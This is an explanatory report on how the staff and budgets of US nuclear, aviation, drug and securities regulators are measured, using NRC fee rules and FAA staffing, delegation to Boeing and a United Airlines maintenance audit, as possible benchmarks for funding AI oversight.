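# What nuclear, aviation, drug and financial regulators cost, and what that suggests for AI oversight

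## What does a regulator-to-industry ratio measure, and why apply it to AI?

A government that wants to oversee AI companies has to decide how many people to hire and how much money to give them. AI oversight is too new to have a track record to settle this, so people often look to older regulators, which have published budgets and staff numbers for decades. They divide a regulator's staff or budget by some measure of the industry it oversees, such as revenue or the number of firms, to get a *resource ratio*. Multiplying that ratio by the same measure of the AI industry gives a *top-down estimate* of what AI oversight would need.

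Four American agencies are often used for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and users of radioactive material. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, and also runs the country's air traffic control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs and medical devices can be sold, and inspects makers and sellers of food, medicine and tobacco. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces disclosure rules on companies that sell shares to the public, and examines firms that trade and manage investments.

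Researchers had mostly picked such cases by intuition until Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched the whole federal government in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*. They scored agencies on how many restrictions their rules contain, how many of their staff hold doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. On the combined score, the SEC was at the 99th percentile, the NRC at the 98th, the FDA at the 97th and the FAA at the 96th. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve ranked first and second, above all four, and the EPA's score was nearly twice the Federal Reserve's. Anderson-Samways and colleagues present the list as cases worth studying and state that it is not an endorsement.

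An early version of this comparison for AI used regulators' total funding rather than a ratio. In 2023 the UK government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators, each applying five general principles in its own field. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for much more funding to support that plan. It noted that British regulation in fields such as civil nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines, road and rail gets tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and argued that governing AI would be a challenge on a similar scale. It gave no figure for any single regulator and did not divide funding by industry size, so its benchmark did not depend on how large the AI industry was.

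In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) calculated how many public staff nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, had per billion dollars of industry revenue, then scaled the results to the AI industry. They reasoned that AI needs roughly the same staffing ratio as industries with similarly serious risks and similarly few dominant firms. They call the figures a first, simplistic estimate and concede that the size of the AI industry need not track the demand for audits. If that demand depends on how many new models come out and how dangerous they are, revenue is a poor guide to the staff required.

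### Four ratios for one agency

A hypothetical agency has a budget of $100 million and a staff of 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs; one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year). It oversees five companies with combined revenue of $200 billion a year and rules on 20 licence applications a year.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per billion dollars of industry revenue | 400 ÷ 200 | 2 |
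| Budget as a share of industry revenue | $100 million ÷ $200 billion | 0.05% |
| Staff per regulated firm | 400 ÷ 5 | 80 |
| Budget per decision | $100 million ÷ 20 | $5 million |

A campaigner for stricter oversight would quote the first two rows. The agency has 2 staff per billion dollars of industry sales, compared with about 29 for American aviation according to Stein and colleagues, and it costs five cents for every $100 the industry earns. The companies would quote the last two rows, which show 80 officials per company and $5 million per licence. All four figures are correct, but they support opposing arguments because the industry has high sales and few companies. If the same agency oversaw 4,000 small firms with $10 billion in total sales, it would have 40 staff per billion dollars but only one official for every ten firms.

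Ratios can also change when the oversight hasn't. If the five companies double their sales, staff per billion dollars falls from 2 to 1, though the same 400 people still oversee the same five firms. Budget per decision can overstate the cost of licensing, because it includes the entire budget even if most of the staff spend their time on inspections.

Scholars of financial regulation used such ratios well before anyone applied them to AI. *Variation in the Intensity of Financial Regulation* (Jackson, 2007) tentatively compared regulatory costs between countries. *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) compiled securities regulators' staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of GDP for several dozen countries. Canada had nearly 39 staff per million people and Spain slightly more than eight.

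They argued for counting money and staff because legal powers on paper can be misleading. A regulator with wide powers and almost no staff is unlikely to use them much. France scored high on an index of its regulator's formal powers, yet that regulator's budget was about $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, roughly a third of the average.

But staff and budget are inputs, so a resource ratio measures how much effort a government has paid for, not how much safety or honesty that effort produced. Jackson and Roe accept that an agency can hire cronies or spend its money on something other than enforcement, and that a small agency can achieve a lot by choosing its cases well. They considered measuring results instead, such as fines and convictions, but decided against it. Many countries publish no such data, and a low number of fines may mean either that the regulator is inactive or that it deters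 people from breaking the rules. Jackson and the legal scholar Jeffery Zhang also acknowledge in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) that a comparison of many countries at one moment can't easily show what caused what.

### Whom to count

The numerator can count all of a regulator's staff or only those who inspect firms and review their products. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) provides the best available count of the second group, covering the 19 largest federal business regulators. A "monitor" here is an official, such as a bank examiner or reactor inspector, whose core power is to obtain non-public information from businesses routinely, without first suspecting them of anything. The study compares the number of monitors at each agency with the number of legal staff, mostly using figures up to the end of 2016.

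| Agency | Monitors | Legal staff | Monitors as a share of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 11,493 | 203 | 98% |
| FAA | 4,388 | 342 | 93% |
| NRC | 1,641 | 115 | 93% |
| SEC | 1,631 | 1,466 | 53% |

The last column counts only monitors and lawyers, so the FDA's 98% is not a share of all its employees. Monitors far outnumber lawyers at the FDA, FAA and NRC, but the SEC has nearly as many people in its enforcement and general counsel's offices as it has monitors. An estimate for AI based on the SEC's total headcount would therefore include a large litigation staff as well as examiners.

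These counts are approximate. Many agencies do not label their monitors as such, so Van Loo had to judge which job categories qualified. The FDA total includes scientists, engineers and medical officers, some of whom may do no monitoring. The FAA total omits 418 people in a general inspection and enforcement category, because Van Loo could not find out what each of them did.

Stein and colleagues reached a much lower number for the FAA. They started with 5,140 staff in its Flight Standards service and 1,354 in aircraft certification, using a 2021 FAA document. They assumed that Flight Standards staff divide evenly among three areas of work, kept the area that includes inspection, and subtracted a fifth of it for enforcement. They also assumed that aircraft certification staff divide evenly among six tasks, and kept two of those. This left 1,822 people, which they divided by about $63 billion,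 their estimate of American revenue from commercial aircraft, based on a 2023 market report.

The 1,822 auditors come to 29 per billion dollars of revenue. On the same revenue, Van Loo's 4,388 monitors would come to 70 per billion, and all 6,494 staff in the two services would come to 103. The ratio for one agency therefore varies more than threefold depending on which employees are counted, and none of these counts includes the air traffic controllers.

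Inspectors who work outside the agency also complicate the count. Van Loo notes that the 644 federal inspectors who check trucks and buses are only 5% of the people doing that job, because most of the others work for the states. In accounting, Stein and colleagues count just two SEC employees, which gives a ratio of practically zero. Those two handle appointments and the budget for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit under SEC supervision that inspects audit firms. Some regulators also use *delegated oversight*, assigning checks to outsiders who are often employees of the regulated company. Leaving all these people out understates the cost of oversight, but counting them is also a problem because an inspector paid by the company may be less independent than one paid by the government.

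### What to divide by

A ratio makes sense only if its numerator and denominator cover the same activity. Dividing all 11,493 FDA monitors by the sales of drug companies would count the people who check tobacco shops as part of drug oversight. The FDA carried out 164,696 tobacco inspections in 2016.

The ratio depends on which revenue it uses. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, Stein and colleagues count 36 NRC staff and report about 67 per billion dollars of revenue, more than double their aviation figure. They divide by revenue from cybersecurity products and services for the nuclear industry, which works out to roughly half a billion dollars. Dividing the same 36 staff by the plants' electricity sales would have given a far smaller ratio.

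National totals have a similar weakness. Hong Kong and Luxembourg rank highest in Jackson and Roe's tables, largely because finance makes up so much of their economies. Their regulators have more to watch per resident, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean stricter supervision.

Counting facilities or inspections avoids the revenue problem but treats very different tasks as equal. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants all year, whereas an FDA tobacco inspection is a single surprise visit to a shop. The NRC would look extravagant beside the FDA on cost per site, but the comparison would not show whether either agency had the right number of people.

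### Who pays

Governments fund regulators in three main ways. Under the first, general taxation, the legislature gives the invented agency $100 million in tax revenue for the year (an *appropriation*).

*User fees* shift some of the cost to the regulated companies. Suppose the legislature gives the agency only $40 million and each of the 20 licence applications carries a $3 million fee. The total is still $100 million, but if applications rise to 30, the agency has $130 million to spend. *Federal User Fees* (2015), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that some individual regulatory fees raise more than $1 billion a year. The FDA has come to rely more on fees over past decades, and the Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports critics' concern that such reliance could change an agency's incentives.

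In the third arrangement, the fees offset an appropriation. If the legislature votes $100 million, the agency spends it and the industry's payments reimburse the treasury. The agency still has $100 million if the fees bring in more than expected. The SEC works this way, and so does the NRC for most of its budget. The last two arrangements are less distinct in practice, because Congress also has some control over user fees. Under the budget rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*, payers of user fees must belong to a group that the agency regulates or benefits, and the agency may spend the money only on the activity the fees are meant to fund, subject to annual appropriations.

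Fee funding can also distort a budget ratio, because some published figures give an agency's gross budget and others give the net appropriation left after fees. If fees cover the invented agency's whole $100 million budget, the ratio to industry revenue is 0.05% using the gross budget and zero using the net appropriation.

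## What does nuclear oversight cost, and how does the industry pay for it?

The NRC had a budget of $971.5 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and oversaw 95 operating power reactors, according to the final fee rule it issued in June (NRC, 2026). That is about $10.2 million per reactor. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* shows that the budget paid for 2,802 full-time-equivalent staff, or about 29.5 per reactor.

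The NRC's budget is an estimated 3.1% of the nuclear industry's electricity sales. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $31.2 billion at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. At $30, the budget would be 4.2% of sales, and at $60 it would be 2.1%.

| Ratio, fiscal 2026 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per reactor | $971.5 million ÷ 95 | $10.2 million |
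| Budget for power reactors only, per reactor | $682.4 million ÷ 95 | $7.2 million |
| Staff per reactor | 2,802 ÷ 95 | 29.5 |
| Budget as a share of estimated electricity revenue | $971.5 million ÷ $31.2 billion | 3.1% |
| Staff per billion dollars of estimated revenue | 2,802 ÷ 31.2 | 90 |

The table's second row is lower than the first because it excludes the NRC's oversight of nuclear fuel plants and about 2,200 hospitals, companies and other users of radioactive material. The $682.4 million still includes some reviews of new reactor designs.

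For fiscal 2027, the NRC plans to assign 280 full-time-equivalent staff to inspect operating reactors and make sure they follow the rules. Counting only those staff gives 9 per billion dollars instead of 90.

A regulator's budget per reactor can rise while its workforce shrinks. The NRC's budget grew by $27.4 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, mainly to pay for work on advanced reactors and construction linked to an office move, while its budgeted staff fell by 119.

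For fiscal 2027, the NRC asked Congress for $892.3 million and 2,606 full-time-equivalent staff, cuts of 8.1% and 7.0%. Divided across 95 reactors, that would be $9.4 million and about 27 people per reactor. The requested workforce is 18.2% smaller than the one Congress funded in 2018.

Many employees have already left. The NRC grew by 82 people in fiscal 2023 and 68 in 2024, but in 2025 it lost 335 and hired only 105. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026) found a net loss of about 500 people from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A federal program that let employees agree to leave at a later date accounts for 113 departures. The 2,802 figure is what the budget allowed for, so fewer people may be at work.

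### From the budget to the bill

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to collect about 100% of its budget, minus the cost of activities the law excludes, from the companies and institutions it regulates. This arrangement is called *fee recovery*. After those exclusions, the NRC set fees to cover 84% of its 2026 budget.

| Step, fiscal 2026 | Millions of dollars |
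|---|---|
| Total budget | 971.5 |
| Minus excluded activities | −152.6 |
| Amount to recover | 818.9 |
| Minus expected service fees | −188.2 |
| Minus an adjustment for late payments | −0.1 |
| Annual fees | 630.6 |

Half of the excluded money, $76.4 million, covers items that the NRC's commissioners have chosen not to fund through fees. These include discounts for small businesses, exemptions for non-profit educational institutions and support for states that license radioactive materials themselves. Taxpayers also pay $20.6 million for international work and $19.2 million for developing rules and methods for advanced reactors.

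The NRC charges a company service fees for work specific to that company, such as reviewing its licence application or inspecting its plant. Annual fees pay for work that the NRC can't bill to one company, such as research and writing rules.

The net appropriation left after fees was $152.6 million in 2026, or only $1.6 million per reactor.

Power reactors pay most of the annual fees. To set their fee, the NRC started with the $682.4 million it had budgeted for them and subtracted $158.6 million in expected service fees. Small adjustments for transport, waste and late payments brought this to $527.6 million. The NRC divided that equally among the 95 reactors, or $5,554,000 each. Every operating reactor also pays $325,000 towards oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning, for a total of $5,879,000. An average reactor generates about 8.2 million megawatt-hours a year, so the annual fees cost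 it about 72 cents per megawatt-hour.

Operators pay the same fee for a large reactor as for a smaller one. The fee for small modular reactors, which are much smaller than today's plants, would depend on their power, but none is operating in the United States yet.

For other licensees, the NRC does adjust annual fees to the work involved. It scores each type of fuel plant by how much safety and security work that type requires, so a plant that handles highly enriched uranium pays $5.8 million a year and one that handles low-enriched uranium pays $2.0 million. Users of radioactive material share a bill of $47.3 million under a formula that reflects their application fees and how often the NRC inspects them. The smallest businesses pay no more than $1,100 for each category of licence.

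### What happens when reactors close

When some reactors shut down, annual fees for the rest can rise. If ten of the 95 reactors closed and the NRC still needed $527.6 million from the group, the fee for each of the other 85 would rise 12%, to $6.21 million, even with no change in its own oversight.

In reality the NRC would save some money, because it would have fewer plants to inspect. But it would also lose the service fees that the closed plants had paid for inspections. If it kept the same staff, it would have to recover their cost through annual fees, which would rise by more than 12%.

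The 2019 Act also limits the annual fee to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which was $6,537,000 in 2026. If the NRC still had to collect $527.6 million, the fee would be just below the limit after 14 closures and above it after 15. The NRC could not then recover its full costs without exceeding the limit. The Act requires the agency to do each "to the maximum extent practicable", so it isn't clear whether recovering costs or staying within the limit would take priority.

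A milder version of the problem occurred in 2026. Expected service fees from the power reactor group fell by $15.5 million, partly because the NRC had finished reviewing a new reactor design and had found ways to review licence renewals in fewer hours, while the group's budget rose by $13.5 million. The annual fee rose by 4.4%. It would have risen by 5.5% if the Palisades plant in Michigan had not returned to operation and started paying a share.

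### Hourly rates and fee caps

For most service fees, the NRC charges $337 per hour of professional staff time. It calculates this rate by dividing $788.9 million of salaries and support costs by the 2.34 million hours that its direct staff, such as reviewers and inspectors, are expected to spend on their core work. It assumes 1,481 such hours per person per year, after leave, training and general administration. A full year of one reviewer's billable time therefore costs about $499,000.

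Less than half of the NRC's hourly rate, about $154, covers the salaries and benefits of the direct staff who do the reviews. Another $49 covers what the NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* call indirect support, such as supervisors, administrative assistants and travel. The remaining amount, about $133, goes to agency-wide costs, including computer systems, personnel services and the inspector general.

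Those agency-wide costs barely fall when staff numbers do. The NRC budgeted for 121 fewer direct staff in 2026 than in 2025, but these costs fell only from $313.8 million to $312.3 million. They were spread over fewer billable hours, so the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337. When one commenter asked why the costs had barely changed, the NRC replied that it still had to maintain infrastructure such as offices, security and information technology.

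The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the approval of new nuclear technology, gives developers of advanced reactors a reduced rate of $154 an hour. This rate covers only the salaries and benefits of the NRC's direct reactor staff. For a 10,000-hour review, a developer pays $1.54 million instead of $3.37 million. The NRC may not pass the remaining support costs on to existing plants. The Act adds them to the excluded activities, so taxpayers cover them, at $19.4 million in 2026.

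President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, called for fixed deadlines for the NRC's decisions and for caps on service fees to enforce them. The NRC has left the deadlines to a later rule, but the caps took effect on 1 October 2026. Fees are capped at $30.1 million for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor with no earlier approvals, $14.6 million for the same licence for an advanced reactor, and $5.4 million for renewing a reactor's licence. The NRC can set a lower cap for a simpler application, and the caps don't cover the advice it gives before a company applies.

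The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning that the applicant caused a substantial delay or significant extra work, and a diligent applicant could have avoided it. A government shutdown doesn't count.

If a combined licence review costs $35 million through no fault of the applicant, the applicant pays $30.1 million, and the NRC cannot charge the other $4.9 million to that company or to anyone else it regulates. The NRC says the 2019 Act's rules on fee recovery allow it to deal with such overruns, and it mentions its power to exclude activities from fees. Taxpayers would then pay the $4.9 million. The extra staff hours could also slow other reviews.

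The NRC (2026) argued that the caps would help companies budget because they would know the maximum fee in advance. Some commenters on the rule feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have a reason to drag out their dealings with the agency. The NRC disagreed. It expects the caps to make its staff look for serious safety issues early, and it thinks applicants will cooperate because they could lose the cap if they cause delays. It is too early to know who is right.

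### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors are the best-known part of nuclear oversight but a small part of the NRC's workforce. The agency bases them at every nuclear plant, traditionally at least two per site. They walk through the plant, observe the control room, check maintenance and safety tests, and are on hand when something goes wrong. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect more technical matters. The US has about 55 plant sites, so two residents at each would be about 110 people, or 4% of the budgeted staff.

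The NRC is reducing the staff it assigns to overseeing operating reactors, a category that includes inspections. The budget provided for 510 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and 485 in 2026, and the NRC requested 445 for 2027. It attributes the proposed 2027 cut to streamlining inspections, in line with a section of the ADVANCE Act on improving oversight. These figures don't translate directly into inspection hours or show whether resident inspectors or visiting specialists will do less. The NRC lists resident inspectors among its critical workforce needs.

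### Too large and slow, or cut too far?

People who think the NRC is too large can cite the agency-wide overheads that make up about 40% of its hourly rate. Several commenters on the 2026 fee rule raised concerns about the size of the budget. The savings on licence renewals also suggest that earlier reviews took more hours than necessary, although fewer hours could mean that reviewers are checking less.

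Some of the reforms aim to remove duplicate work. One rule lets companies reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments when they apply for a commercial reactor licence, though lawmakers and other organisations had expressed concern about it (Wilkinson, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, October 2026).

One argument that the cuts have gone too far is that the NRC lost about 500 people while it was expecting a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. NRC officials and most of the people GAO interviewed from outside the agency said that departures and competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years. According to its budget document, the NRC often succeeds in recruiting entry-level staff and trains them at length, then struggles to keep them as their value to private employers nears its peak.

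Congress tried to help through the ADVANCE Act, which gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers. The agency had said in April that it didn't need them because it expected a reorganisation and further efficiency gains. GAO was less satisfied, because the NRC had repeatedly delayed the planning tool for its critical staffing needs and was cutting staff before it had finished identifying those needs.

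The disagreement is largely about how much faster the NRC can review an application. Its 2027 budget request includes 306 full-time-equivalent staff for new reactors, down from 317 in 2026. If applications increase as expected, the NRC will have to spend fewer hours on each one or take longer to decide. Supporters of the reforms expect standardised applications and dedicated review teams to save enough time. Those savings are plausible for repeated designs, but many advanced reactors will be the first of their kind.

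According to a letter to the NRC's chairman that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, the agency's overhaul of its rules includes 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined dose thresholds. The letter expresses support for a more efficient NRC, but doubt about whether the agency has adequately evaluated the changes' combined effect on safety and security. It also includes questions about how many staff hours the rewrite has taken, what it has cost, and how much of that cost will appear in the annual fees of hospitals and other users of radioactive material.

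## How many people oversee aviation safety, and how much is left to the companies?

Only about 8% of the FAA's budget pays for safety oversight. According to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, the agency had $22.6 billion in regular funding in fiscal 2026, and $1.80 billion of that went to the division that certifies and inspects aircraft, airlines and pilots. Air traffic control, including its equipment and modernisation, took about $12.9 billion, or 57%. Another $4.6 billion went to airports, mostly as grants.

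If supplemental money from Congress is included, the FAA's 2026 total rises to $27.2 billion and the safety arm's share falls to 6.6%. In 2025, when the supplement included $12.5 billion for air traffic control, the share was less than 5%, although the safety arm's own budget was slightly larger than in 2026.

The FAA's safety arm employed 7,477 people in January 2026, according to the agency's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. The whole agency has 44,979 employees, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026), which describes a September report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA. The safety arm has about 17% of the staff, and most of the others work in air traffic control.

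A staffing ratio based on the whole FAA is not a useful benchmark for AI oversight, because most of the agency's staff guide aircraft, maintain radar or manage airport grants, and AI oversight has no equivalent of those jobs. Relative to the $63 billion of commercial aircraft revenue that Stein and colleagues used, the whole agency has 714 staff per billion dollars and the safety arm has 119.

### Inspectors and engineers

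About two-thirds of the safety arm's staff are inspectors or engineers. Inspectors check whether airlines, repair stations, factories and pilots follow the rules, and engineers evaluate the designs of aircraft, engines and propellers. The others include data analysts, people who write regulations, staff who handle pilots' medical certificates, and administrators.

The FAA lost more inspectors and engineers than it hired in fiscal 2025. The table's figures come from the workforce plan and from Ryan's article *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* on the aviation news site AVweb.

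| | Inspectors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, fiscal 2025 | 4,086 | 728 |
| Hired in 2025 | 338 | 60 |
| Lost in 2025 | 424 | 91 |
| Hiring target for 2026 | 351 | 90 |
| Expected average loss per year, 2026–2035 | 292 | 66 |
| Forecast staff, 2035 | 4,888 | 810 |

The forecast growth depends on fewer people leaving. If the FAA met its 2026 hiring target and lost 292 inspectors, it would end the year with 59 more. If it met the target but lost 424 again, it would end the year with 73 fewer.

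Hiring is slow partly because the FAA needs people who already know the industry. The average recruit to the safety arm is 46 years old and the average employee is 54. The agency competes with airlines and manufacturers for the same people, and offers some inspectors $25,000 to take jobs in places where it struggles to recruit.

The count of safety staff depends on the FAA's internal categories. Inspectors who check runway lighting and emergency equipment at airports have the same job classification as those in the safety arm, but they work in another part of the agency and the safety workforce plan doesn't include them. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the FAA replaced the plan's staff categories in 2025 and restored the old ones in 2026. An apparent change in the number of "safety critical" staff across those years could therefore be due to relabeling rather than a change in staffing.

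### What each inspector has to cover

At the end of 2025 the FAA oversaw 308,793 aircraft, 7,066 certified air operators and 1,312 approved manufacturers. It also oversaw 1.4 million active pilots, about a third of whom fly only drones.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per inspector | 308,793 ÷ 4,086 | 76 |
| Manufacturers per manufacturing inspector | 1,312 ÷ 251 | 5.2 |
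| Safety budget per aircraft | $1.80 billion ÷ 308,793 | $5,829 |
| Inspectors and engineers per billion dollars of commercial aircraft revenue | 4,814 ÷ 63 | 76 |

The second row matches staff to workload best, because it includes only the non-supervisory inspectors who work on manufacturing. But Boeing and a small parts maker still count as one manufacturer each.

The last row has a different flaw, which is that it divides all the inspectors by commercial revenue. At least 1,616 of them work on general aviation, which includes private flying, while 980 work on air carriers, so the ratio overstates how many inspectors oversee the airline industry.

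The FAA decides how many people it needs with a *bottom-up estimate*, which starts from the tasks of oversight instead of the size of the industry, as ratios like these do. It lists what its inspectors and engineers do, works out the average hours each activity takes, and multiplies those hours by the number of times it expects to do the activity in each of the next ten years. Managers then adjust the results for changes such as the growth of drones.

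A weakness of the method is that it starts from the work staff have done in the past. If a shortage leads inspectors to skip or shorten visits, the recorded hours fall, and the model could treat the reduced effort as normal. The FAA says it tries to measure how staffing shortfalls change what its employees do, which should correct for some of this.

### Who checks on the FAA's behalf

The FAA leaves much of the checking to people it doesn't employ. It authorises private individuals, called *designees*, to do specific tasks such as testing pilots or approving technical data about an aircraft. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 designees, about 1.8 for each of its 4,814 inspectors and engineers.

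That ratio overstates how much engineering and inspection work the designees do. The total includes 2,320 medical designees, most of them doctors who examine pilots. The FAA lists 449,271 pilot medical examinations. If that is an annual total, each medical designee averages about 194 a year, or fewer than one per working day. The 5,959 designees in aircraft certification and flight standards outnumber the inspectors and engineers by about 1.2 to one. The FAA's figures are headcounts, so a designee who works one day a month counts as much as a full-time inspector.

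A broader definition of checking would also include the 37,357 mechanics with authority to inspect aircraft and the 11,550 "check airmen" who test other pilots. Adding both groups to the designees would raise the ratio to about 12 outsiders for every FAA inspector or engineer, although some people may belong to more than one group.

The FAA also delegates to whole organisations. Under *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), it lets a company set up a unit of its own employees who can inspect products, approve designs or issue certificates on the agency's behalf. There are 72 such organisations, of which 63 deal with aircraft certification. FAA staff supervise each unit and decide how much authority it has, but they don't repeat all of its work.

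The FAA has 76 inspectors and engineers per billion dollars of commercial aircraft revenue, or 211 people per billion if its 8,452 designees are included. A government that adopted the lower ratio without also delegating work to designees would get much less checking than aviation does.

Supporters of delegation argue that it uses expertise the government would struggle to hire and keeps reviews from delaying production. FAA employees' unions challenged the case for expanding delegation in a 2017 report, *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"*. Managers had told them that the reasons for the expansion included pressure from Congress, industry complaints about waiting for the FAA, and a lack of resources. The unions called the claims about resources inaccurate and said that the system already had deficiencies and that taking FAA engineers out of key decisions could harm safety.

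### Boeing's delegated unit

Boeing's ODA unit has about 1,000 members, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, so it is larger than the FAA's entire engineering workforce. The workforce plan lists 57 non-supervisory inspectors assigned to manufacturers of large transport aircraft, a number the FAA expected to fall to 53 in 2026. It has no separate figure for the office that oversees Boeing. Boeing's unit has roughly 18 members for each of the 57 inspectors, but the comparison is loose because the 57 exclude the FAA engineers who review Boeing's designs.

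Replacing the unit with 1,000 government staff would add about $241 million a year to the safety arm's budget, or 13%, based on its cost of about $241,000 per employee. Finding 1,000 qualified people would be much harder than paying them, since the agency hired only 60 engineers in 2025.

The members of Boeing's unit act for the FAA but stay on the company's payroll, according to SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing engineers. Their decisions can delay an aircraft that their employer wants to deliver. The Senate Commerce Committee described a similar conflict at the engine maker GE, where a whistleblower was responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing them to pass those tests.

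The dangers of delegation became widely known after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently how Boeing planned to certify it. Delegation had left the agency without the knowledge to supervise the work it handed over.

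The FAA later accused Boeing of interfering with delegated staff in South Carolina, where the company builds the 787. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the agency proposed a $1.07 million penalty over their management structure. The FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers without approved positions in the delegation program from November 2017 to July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019.

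Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required an expert panel to examine companies that design and build large airliners under delegated authority, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and ran or examined seven surveys. Its final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024.

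The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The company could still punish unit members through their salaries or furlough rankings. Some of them doubted that they could report safety concerns openly without reprisal. The panel concluded that these risks affected how well unit members could do their delegated work. Its findings do not address the cause of either crash, because its mandate did not include investigating particular accidents.

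In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency has since revised its procedures to strengthen oversight of unit members and set out how to identify and deal with interference.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. This was a production failure, whereas the earlier 737 MAX crashes had exposed problems in how the design was approved. After the blowout and complaints that Boeing was putting undue pressure on its production staff, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) examined the FAA's oversight of the company's factories. It found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving production problems were ineffective.

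Delegation and short staffing can make each other worse. The Congressional Research Service (2024) listed heavy reliance on delegation and the FAA's trouble recruiting, training and keeping inspectors among the obstacles to effective oversight of Boeing. A regulator with too few experts has a reason to delegate more, but it needs experts to check the delegates' work.

The FAA is returning more certification authority to Boeing. In November 2026 the Inspector General opened a new audit of how the agency oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens* (2026).

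### The United Airlines audit

Oversight of airlines can also fall short when the regulator does the inspections itself. In February 2026 the Inspector General published an audit of the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* reports that it was the fifth in a series on airline maintenance that Congress had requested. Auditors chose United partly because of a run of incidents in 2024. On consecutive days that March, one of its aircraft rolled off a runway in Houston and another lost a tyre while taking off from San Francisco.

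The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and included interviews with inspectors. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026), then acting Inspector General, told a House subcommittee that a third of the inspector positions in the FAA's United office were vacant. The office had only two inspectors for an engine operation that handled more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. The national average of 76 aircraft per inspector does not show shortages like these.

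FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone an on-site inspection if they lack the resources for it. Inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to inspect virtually instead when the office lacked staff or money for travel (Yamat, 2026, *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*, Associated Press). In 2024 the office did about 40% of the on-site inspections due at United's maintenance facilities virtually, according to the aviation news site Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026).

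An inspector working remotely can miss a fault that would be visible in the hangar. When an item had to be checked in person, inspectors often marked it "not observable", a label the FAA intended for cases such as assessing de-icing in summer. The inspection then looked complete even though nobody had checked the item.

The records can also mislead the FAA about what to inspect next. The agency sets inspection priorities with risk models, and Behm told the subcommittee that these models don't account for the extra uncertainty of a virtual inspection. If the FAA had postponed the visits instead, the shortage would at least have been visible.

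The audit doesn't establish that missed inspections caused United's incidents. The FAA did its own in-depth review of the airline after the 2024 events and said it found no significant safety issues. One airline with a bad year isn't a representative sample either, although earlier audits had found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of maintenance at American, Southwest and Allegiant. The DOT Office of Inspector General also audited the FAA's oversight of SkyWest in 2025, and Behm said that inspectors there had not always followed the agency's guidance on dealing with violations.

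The Inspector General made six recommendations, including matching the number and expertise of inspectors to each airline's fleet. The FAA accepted five and planned to address them by the end of 2026. It promised to approach inspector capacity more systematically and to review its policy on when staff should postpone an inspection. United said it had long supported giving the FAA the resources it needs.

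### Who pays for aviation oversight

Airlines and manufacturers pay few direct fees for the FAA's oversight. The Airport and Airway Trust Fund pays for about 95% of the agency's spending on operations, which covers both the safety arm and air traffic control, and general taxation pays for nearly all the rest. The fund's money comes mainly from taxes on passenger tickets, air freight and aviation fuel.

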